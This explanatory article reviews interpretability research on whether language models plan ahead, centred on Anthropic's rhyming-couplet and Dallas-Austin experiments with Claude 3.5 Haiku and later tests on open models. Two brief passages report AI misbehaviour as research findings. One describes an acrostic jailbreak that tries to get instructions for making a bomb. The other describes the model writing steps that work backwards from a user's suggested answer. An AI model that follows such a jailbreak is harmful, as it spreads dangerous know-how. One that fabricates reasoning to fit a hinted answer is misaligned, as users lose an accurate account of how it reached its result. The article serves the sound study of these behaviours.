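# Anthropic's circuit-tracing evidence of planning and the "stochastic parrot" description of language models

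## The parrot description and early tests for planning, 2020 to 2024

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The name sums up their view that a language model stitches word sequences together by probability, without reference to meaning. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in it, and commentators have cited that finding against the parrot description. Whether the finding counts against the description depends on what the description claims and how these models produce text.

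### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. It then uses the last layer's list for the final token to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This whole computation is called a forward pass. A program picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) give it the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in". The first pass ranks "New" highest. After "New" is added to the text, the next pass ranks "York" highest.

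No step in this loop drafts a sentence in advance, but a mechanism called attention lets the layers at later positions use the internal activity at earlier ones. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) lists this as one of only two channels between positions. The other is the chosen token, which re-enters at the bottom layer. Attention carries information only upward through the layers, so shallow layers at later positions cannot use what a deep layer computed earlier. If a model does choose a word in advance, either that word must be represented in activity that later passes can use, or each pass must compute it again.

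### The octopus and the parrot

The parrot description grew out of an earlier argument about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that a speaker can use $e$ to evoke. Understanding means getting from $e$ to $i$. Someone who understands "Open the window!" connects the sounds to what the speaker wants done and to the window itself.

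Bender and Koller's thought experiment puts two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands joined by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages, and A may well accept it. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" to anything.

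Bender and Koller tried the plea about the bear on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots would give A usable advice, so the story's prediction about behaviour no longer holds. Their argument about learning doesn't depend on that prediction, because it concerns what the training data lack. In their second example, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, and then asked to execute a program. The code's form alone doesn't show what running it would do. When colleagues objected that such code includes unit tests, which do pair inputs with outputs, Bender and Koller conceded that these would supply a partial link to meaning. They also granted that BERT, a widely used model of the time, had probably learned an incomplete reflection of meaning.

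The argument's definition of meaning and its scope are both open to dispute. In *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of Bender, the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning replies that meaning need not consist only of a mapping to the world. He favours the distributional view, in which a description of the contexts where a word appears is already its meaning, and a model trained on billions of words has plenty of information about those contexts. As for scope, Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they allow that training data containing more than form could teach some aspects of meaning. Commercial chatbots are also trained on human ratings of their answers, so it isn't obvious that the 2020 argument, read strictly, still covers them.

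The 2021 passage is part of an explanation of why people take machine-generated text to be meaningful. Bender and Gebru write that readers always form a picture of the person behind the words, and that because a language model's text has no such person behind it, the reader supplies the coherence. They describe a model, however its output looks, as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They add that the text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

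This is an inference from how models learn, not from inspecting a model's insides. Bender and Koller had already reviewed some behavioural experiments that supported it. In one, BERT scored surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension until researchers added negated versions of the questions. The words that had hinted at the right answer then occurred equally often with right and wrong answers, and BERT's score fell to chance. This is good evidence that one model used a shallow shortcut on one task, but it doesn't show what larger models do on other tasks.

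### Three claims in one phrase

People use "stochastic parrot" to make at least three claims, and these do not stand or fall together.

The claim about output, that the system emits one token at a time, is true by construction. No experiment on planning could overturn it, because a model that had planned a whole poem before writing the first word would still output it one token at a time.

The claim about mechanism is that a language model's internal computation only recombines surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. This claim is empirical, and a finding about planning could count against it. If a model represents a word it has not yet written, and that representation shapes the words leading up to it, then describing each word as simply following from the ones before it leaves out part of the mechanism. The parrot description's word "haphazardly" would also be wrong.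 How much this weakens the claim depends on how broadly one reads "surface pattern". A table of word pairs clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether an internal representation of a rhyme several words ahead does.

The claim about meaning is that the system has no access to meaning or communicative intent. Evidence of planning cannot count against this claim under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, because an internal representation of "rabbit" that steers a line toward a rhyme connects words only with other words and with sounds, not with rabbits. Aiming to end a line on "rabbit" is also not an intent to tell anyone anything. Bender and Koller considered and rejected the objection that a network's internal representations might themselves count as meanings. Someone who shares Manning's view could give the same finding more weight, but that conclusion would depend largely on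 their theory of meaning.

In practice, the claims appear together. In the lecture slides *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) states that a language model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next, then immediately gives the 2021 definition. The first statement accurately describes the training task, but it does not establish what a network must compute to do that task well.

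### Why next-token training permits planning

A model trained to predict the next token may also compute information about later tokens.

Looking ahead can help a model predict even the next token, because people write with goals in mind. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of chess, where predicting a good player's next move may require working out the replies several moves ahead. Similarly, a poet who already has a rhyme in mind chooses the middle of the line to suit it, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will predict the middle of the line better.

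The other reason lies in how training assigns credit. A model in training processes a whole passage and makes an error of some size at every position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to shrink the total. Because later positions read earlier activity through attention, an error at a later token depends partly on computation done at an earlier one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the adjustment as

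$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as used at position $i$. The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ so that a later prediction improves, even if this does nothing for the token that comes immediately after $i$. The forum post illustrates the effect with "The Eiffel Tower". Models begin retrieving facts such as the tower's location as soon as the name appears, although the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location does not help to predict it.

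During basic training, the next token always comes from the existing text, whatever the model predicted. This training therefore rewards a model for preparing for later words, but not for choosing a word because it will make later ones easier to predict. Chatbots also go through later rounds of training that score their own complete answers, which can reward choosing a word for its effect on later ones.

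### Reading future words from a single state

So planning was possible in principle. Researchers first asked whether a model's internal activity contains information about words beyond the next one. Pal and colleagues tried to predict, from GPT-J-6B's activity at one layer and one position, the tokens the model would write, up to three beyond the next one.

Future Lens used two kinds of method. The simpler kind trained linear probes, which are basic classifiers that read information from internal activity, on 100,000 tokens of text. The other, now called activation patching, copied internal activity from the original run into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to "tell me more about" something, and checked whether the new run continued as the original had. The best version replaced that prompt with a ten-token prefix, optimised to draw the information out. Its prediction of the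 token after next matched the model's own output more than 48% of the time. The linear probes matched about half as often, and a baseline built from counts of word pairs matched 20.1% of the time. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas for the immediate next token it peaked at the last layer. It also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

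Pal and colleagues tested only one model, on mostly English text, and only at places where it had correctly predicted the next token. In the patching runs they also supplied the intervening words, so the figure measures how much a single state adds when, for example, "New" is already there and "York" comes next. They did not call the result planning, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why others shouldn't either. A probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, yet the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

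### Preparation or by-product

Wu and colleagues set out two possible explanations for why a model may hold information about later words. Under "pre-caching", the model computes things at one position to help with later predictions, even though they are useless for the current one. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what serves the current prediction, and this happens to be useful later as well.

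To tell the two apart, they trained models "myopically" by deleting the $j > i$ terms from the adjustment above. A myopic model can still read its earlier activity, but training never shapes that activity for later use. The performance gap between a normal and a myopic model measures how much pre-caching matters.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. At each step the model receives a random number $x_n$. It must usually return that number, but with probability $p$ it must instead return $\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$, a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each step and store it for later. Normally trained models learned to do this. Their error, scaled by $p$, was between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models' was between 0.97 and 1.26, and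 always answering zero gives 1.26. The normally trained models stored the sines even at $p = 0.01$, when most of them would never be needed.

Ordinary text gave a much weaker effect. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

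Access to earlier positions gave a total gain of 2.05, and the myopic model kept about 94% of it, so breadcrumbs explain most of the gain at this size. But in the Pythia family of models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training hurt performance more as size increased, and Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest. The forum post reports the same trend from informal runs on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

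Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) qualified this result in a follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found that myopic training hurt performance far more, with a loss of 3.29 against 2.53 without it. So even a very small model can depend heavily on pre-caching if the data require it. The pre-caching did not seem to be for simple grammar, since probes recovered parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model. They also examined features in Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. Features are patterns of internal activity that tend to go with one concept. Those that mattered most for later tokens, relative to the next one, contributed less than others to predicting words up to five tokens ahead. Rofin and colleagues took this as strong evidence that look-ahead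 comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning.

That contrast is too sharp for planning rhymes. If a model represents "rabbit" early in a line and the representation helps it choose the next word, the representation serves the current prediction. A myopic model could therefore learn it too, and the test would count it as breadcrumbs. So a small drop in performance from myopic training is weak evidence about whether models plan rhymes. The results are also averages over ordinary text, in which couplets are rare.

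Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter standard with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to choose words in between that make the planned word fit, which they call backward planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a representation of "accountant" could meet both conditions, because it can also make the model choose "an" instead of "a". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of "Austin" probably meets only the first, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was. To check either condition, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the text changes. They credit a 2025 study of rhyming couplets by Anthropic, where Ameisen is a researcher, as the first to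 do this.

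## Anthropic's experiments of March 2025

Anthropic published the rhyming study on 27 March 2025 in one of a pair of papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for following a language model's internal steps on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. The two cases most relevant to the parrot description are a question that seems to require an intermediate fact and the rhyming couplet. How much they can show depends on how the method works.

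### From neurons to features

Besides attention, most layers of a language model contain a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes the information at each position using many simple units called neurons. Recording when each neuron becomes active rarely gives a clear picture of what the model is doing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Stanford lecture with the same title as the paper, Joshua Batson showed a neuron that responds to computer code, some Chinese, some mathematics and the hemlock that killed Socrates. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

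Anthropic therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units that people can interpret more easily. These units are the features. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$, the features at that layer take the values

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

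where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then estimates the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by adding up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers contribute:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training penalises the squared difference between this estimate and the real MLP output. It also penalises having many features active at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token. Many of these features match recognisable concepts, which researchers do not specify in advance. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

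Features that write to many layers also make the result shorter to read, because a model often carries the same information through successive layers. According to Batson, one cross-layer feature can then replace dozens of single-layer ones.

### The replacement model and the attribution graph

Replacing the MLPs with the features produces the replacement model, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the two matched for a small 18-layer model, using prompts where that model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their best replacement model gave the same top prediction half the time.

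To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy in two main ways. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the real model's run. These patterns are the weights that set how much each position draws on each earlier one. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the copy computes the output in the same way. No one can interpret the error nodes, but they show how much the features leave out.

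With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic. The input to a feature $t$ is a sum over the earlier nodes $s$ that affect it:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier node and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely next tokens. It shows what information passed from one position to another, but not why attention moved it, because the method treats attention as fixed.

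Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the share of behaviour explained falls by 20%. Researchers interpret the hundreds of remaining nodes largely by hand, and they label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active. In Latent Space's interview *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, the methods paper's lead author, describes a feature the team labelled "say habit", which becomes active just before the word "habit" and makes the model more likely to write "hab".

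The researchers also group features that play the same role on a given prompt. In one example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The prompt asks for an acronym, so it matters only that the word starts with D, and the researchers merge the three into one box in the simplified diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

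The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers test it by steering, which means adding to, suppressing or replacing internal activity while a model runs. They steer Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, not the replacement model, and choose their labels and groups before measuring the results. To suppress a group of features, they usually push its activity well below zero instead of switching it off. Batson says the full effect often requires this, probably because other parts of the model do the same job.

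Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the text the model produces, because some of the internal changes follow automatically from how they apply the steering. They present their cases as existence proofs, drawn from the roughly one in four prompts where the method gave them satisfying insight.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. A model could skip the first step if its training text contained a similar sentence, or if "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often appeared close together.

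The attribution graph contains the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, including one that responds to text about the state's law and politics. Separately, features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which raises the probability of many capitals. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the probability of the answer "Austin".

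The graph also contains a shortcut, with direct positive connections from the "Dallas" features to the "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore conclude that genuine two-step reasoning happens alongside shortcut reasoning. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), mentions only the two-step route and contrasts it with reciting a memorised response.

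A listener at the Stanford lecture asked whether simple statistics could explain the answer, since "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together. Batson replied that "Houston" often occurs with "Dallas" too, yet the model doesn't answer "Houston", so it must at least be using the word "capital". But he granted that "capital" and "Dallas" close together might be enough, and said that the model also answers "Austin" to "the capital of Dallas is". That result fits such a shortcut but doesn't rule out the longer route through Texas, because "Dallas" could activate the Texas features there too.

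The suppression tests checked whether the groups depend on one another as the graph predicts:

| Group suppressed | Groups that weaken | Group largely unaffected | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Texas, "say Austin" | "say a capital" | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital", "say Austin" | Texas | |
| "say a capital" | | | Words that are not capitals |

So the model determines the state and the kind of answer at least partly separately. When it loses the information about Dallas, it still names a state capital, but the wrong one.

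To get features for another state to swap in, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". They found a matching graph, with California features in place of the Texas ones. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". In Batson's further examples, features for Georgia gave "Atlanta" and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". Lindsey and colleagues had to inject the features more strongly when the replacement was not a US state.

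The swap is better evidence for the intermediate step than the graph alone. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin", yet the answer changed to match the injected place. A memorised sentence about Dallas could not produce that result. The swap can't show how much each route contributes in an ordinary run, because the researchers chose how strongly to inject the new features.

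The Dallas case bears on the claim that a model's internal computation only recombines surface patterns, because the model represents and uses "Texas", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The case is not planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because "Austin" is the very next word and there are no words in between for it to influence.

### The rhyme at the line break

In the poetry experiment, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word of the second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense.

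According to Anthropic, the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and deal with the rhyme only at the end of the line. The graph for "rabbit" would then have two parallel paths that met at the last word, one favouring words that fit the sense and one favouring words that rhyme.

Instead, important parts of the graph were at the line break, before the second line began. The line break is a token like any other, so activity there is available at later positions. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. Batson reports that the "rabbit" feature also responds to mentions of rabbits and bunnies in ordinary text.

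The researchers then steered the features at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues report that this strongly changed the probability of the last word, and Anthropic, Batson and the Latent Space interview give examples:

| Steering at the line break | Ending of the second line |
|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" | "habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crabbit" |
| Suppress the features for rhyming with "it" | "blabber", "grabber" or "salad bar" |
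| Inject "green" | "green", which no longer rhymes |

The third row makes sense because the model has separate features for the "ab" sound in "grab", so it still matches that sound when the "it" rhyme is gone.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether adding a "green" feature simply forces the model to write "green", as it might in almost any model, whether or not it plans. They applied the same steering at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". It changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break. If the steering simply forced out a word, one would expect it to work at least as well near the end of the line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were also active only at the line break. So the model seems to store its candidates there for later use, instead of working them out again at each word.

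These results meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning, but backward planning also requires an effect on the words in between. To look for one, the researchers made an attribution graph for the word "like", three words before "rabbit". In this graph, the "rabbit" features from the line break activated features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a", and these promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit".

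They also repeated the earlier steering and let the model write the whole second line again, taking 500 samples per experiment. The structure of the line changed to lead up to the new ending.

To test more than this one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" as planned words in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem opened with a silver moon casting a gentle light, and without injection the model's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". Injecting "green" changed that line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

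The meadow and the word "verdant" prepare for the ending "green", whereas a model that only swapped its last word would have written "Illuminating the peaceful green". This contrast comes up in the Latent Space interview. Few of these poems would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" without steering, so 70% is a large effect. That figure may be slightly too high, because one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". That line also suggests that the feature represents something closer to the idea of a rabbit than to the spelling of the word.

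The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers have inserted, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the model's own planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

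### Why the researchers call it planning

Lindsey and colleagues give three reasons for calling this planning. The model represents several candidate endings for a line at once, rather than a single prediction of what it will write. Steering it towards one candidate changes what it writes. It also works backwards from the chosen ending, selecting earlier words so that the line can end there.

The effects of steering are stronger evidence of planning because they show that the model uses what it represents. Holding several candidate words would not be enough, since a mere forecast of the last word could also be spread over several options. The effect on the middle of the line matters most, because a representation of the final word alone would not produce it.

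The researchers also count a second case as working backwards. They gave the model a problem that involved finding the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and then multiplying by 5. When told that the user's answer was 4, the model worked back from it and wrote an intermediate result of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps consistently led to the new one. *What's the plan?* (2026) also treats such rationalising as implicit planning.

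Planning in this sense doesn't imply that the model deliberates or is aware of a plan. Batson told the Stanford audience that the model had done "some planning in some sense". In the Latent Space interview, Ameisen said it hadn't been certain that language models would represent internally where a sentence was going, and called the result "a pretty big update".

The same model sometimes produces a word without planning it. In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, a user tries to get around the model's safety training by asking it to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The model writes "BOMB", but its attribution graph shows separate paths for the individual letters, which the model never combines into an internal representation of the whole word. It almost always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it then makes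 a mistake, such as "BOMBO" or "BOMH".

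## Objections to the method and tests on open models, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic found the rhyming result in a model that outsiders cannot inspect, using a method whose diagrams describe a stand-in for that model. Critics have objected to both, and Anthropic's researchers raised several of the objections themselves. In 2026, three studies looked for planning in models that anyone can download.

### Whether the graph describes the real model

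The real model may reach an output by a different route from the one in the attribution graph, a problem that Anthropic's researchers call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares it to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list.

Olah, who works at Anthropic, built a small case in which the problem occurs. The model to be imitated computes the absolute value of each number in a list, which takes two neurons per number:

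$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned these same two parts. Olah then repeated one input, three ones followed by zeros, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature that activated on this input and produced a memorised answer, although the model processes the input in the same way as any other. Training penalises having many features active, so one memorised feature incurs a smaller penalty than three general ones. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the model's output responds to small changes in its input, the memorised feature disappeared. Olah describes both the problem and the remedy as very preliminary.

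A 2026 conference paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, reports a related fault in the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand. Its first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, but under a strong enough penalty it used no second-layer features at all. It replaced the two-step computation with a one-step lookup table. The penalty favors this because a feature that is already active can write to every later layer while adding little to the penalty.

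The researchers saw signs of the same fault when they studied how the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 predicts the word "sell" in a standard software licence. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation, but a graph from transcoders that each cover a single layer also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering those features turned "sell" into "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They still couldn't be sure which graph was right, because nobody knows the model's true computation.

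Both faults make a model look more like a lookup table than it is, so they would tend to hide an intermediate step such as "Texas" rather than invent one. They are therefore a weak reason to doubt the Dallas result, although they do show that a graph can match a model's output and still be wrong about the steps the model took.

Anthropic's main answer is that steering tests the graph's predictions on the real model, but this check is coarse. The researchers usually steer whole groups of features and choose the layer where steering has the largest effect. They found that the replacement model predicted the effects of steering reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later. The tests therefore support the main steps of a graph better than its individual arrows. This objection affects the rhyme result less than most, because suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed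 what Claude itself wrote, even if the graph has the details wrong.

### Selection, labels and the strength of steering

In *What's the plan?*, Jim Maar and colleagues object that the evidence for planning in Claude is a few persuasive examples. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their sample is biased by what their tools can detect, and claim only that the mechanisms exist in some contexts. One sound case is enough to support that claim, but not to establish how often Claude plans.

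People also decide what each feature means, and they can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers made several such mistakes when they studied addition. From the text around one feature, they first concluded that it stood for a sum ending in 5, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the error because they could test every pair of numbers below 100. Most concepts can't be tested this exhaustively. Labels can also be too broad. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve, so a label like "say during" covers many narrower features.

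The researchers choose the labels before steering, so they cannot adjust a label to fit the result, but a label that is too broad could still pass the test.

Steering can push a model into states it would never reach by itself. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym, they had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activity. A model pushed that far might respond in ways that reveal little about how it normally works. For the rhyme experiment, the best reply is that the same steering had no effect at other tokens. Disruption alone would also be unlikely to produce a fluent line about a green meadow.

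### Attention and access

Because the method treats attention as fixed, its graphs can omit part of how the model reaches an answer, as Anthropic's researchers show with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer "B" shows the model picking up the letter next to 1945 but leaves out the interesting part, how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Lindsey and colleagues accept the objection and describe part of their own antonym example as a kind of counterexample to the method.

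Outsiders also cannot repeat the work. Maar and colleagues point out that Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary and that training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor, even for a modest model. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a free software library, partly addresses this by letting anyone trace circuits in open models of up to 14 billion parameters. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the circuits for multi-step questions in the small Gemma 2 model look similar to those in Claude. Researchers can now test the method and look for the same mechanisms in open models, but they still can't check what happens inside Claude.

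### Rhyming by looking back

The gap around attention matters for poetry because a model could use attention to rhyme without planning. It can attend to the first line throughout, so it could write most of the second line without considering the rhyme and look up the required sound just before the line ends.

Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism like this in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter version continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line, which brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line. Those features eventually produced "laid".

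A model that plans its rhymes and a model that looks back at the first line's last word can write equally good rhymes, so researchers have to intervene to tell them apart. Changing the activity at that word should change the rhyme in both models, because the model that looks back also uses it. Changing the activity at the line break is more informative, because it should affect the rhyme only if the model has already moved information about the rhyme there.

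### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used 1,050 opening lines, 105 for each of ten rhymes. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they averaged its activity over lines with each ending and added the scaled difference at one token:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

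They tried steering at the last word of the first line and at the line break. Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering, and only the models worst at rhyming fell well short. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

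The words before the rhyme often changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", the smaller of these Gemma models wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To measure backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" came from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". The prompt no longer shows that the line should rhyme with "brick", so if the model still tends to write "trick", the wording of the second line must make that word more likely. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They also completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines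 with the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is present in models with 1 billion parameters or more, though it is weaker in small models.

The researchers found a similar effect outside poetry. When they steered models at the end of a question away from the answer "eye" and towards "heart", all 23 models used "an" less and "a" more before the noun. In another test, they asked Gemma 3 how many keys are left after 4 of 7 are lost. Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When they instead supplied the word "is", the model never wrote "1". The steering therefore seems to have changed the number the model was going to give, not only the verb.

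The open models were harder to steer towards a particular word. Steering between "night" and "light" changed a word's probability by at most 20% in the Gemma 2 model and 50% in the Gemma 3 model. The open models appear to represent mainly the sound of the upcoming rhyme, whereas the features in Claude represented specific words such as "rabbit".

### Fixing the rhyme without shaping the line

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with sentences like the one about the accountant, where the planned noun decides between "a" and "an". All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest never chose it. The "an" cases are the better test because "a" is far more common, so a model can often choose "a" correctly without knowing the noun.

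In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan over a distance of a word or so. However, some smaller models computed that one dog was left and still wrote "there are 1 dog", so computing the coming word isn't enough to get the word before it right.

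Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen took 985 opening lines and, at the end of each, suppressed the features for its rhyme and injected those for another rhyme at seven times their usual activity. The 14-billion-parameter model, which normally rhymed about 60% of the time, then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which they count as forward planning. The steering also changed the middle of the second line.

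Steering changed the middle of the line without preparing it for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by removing the last word from the line the model had written normally and from the line it had written under steering. When they steered the model towards the new rhyme, it finished both lines with that rhyme equally often. Without steering, it finished the line written under steering with the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

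They found some planning over short phrases. For instance, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that the studies measure backward planning differently.

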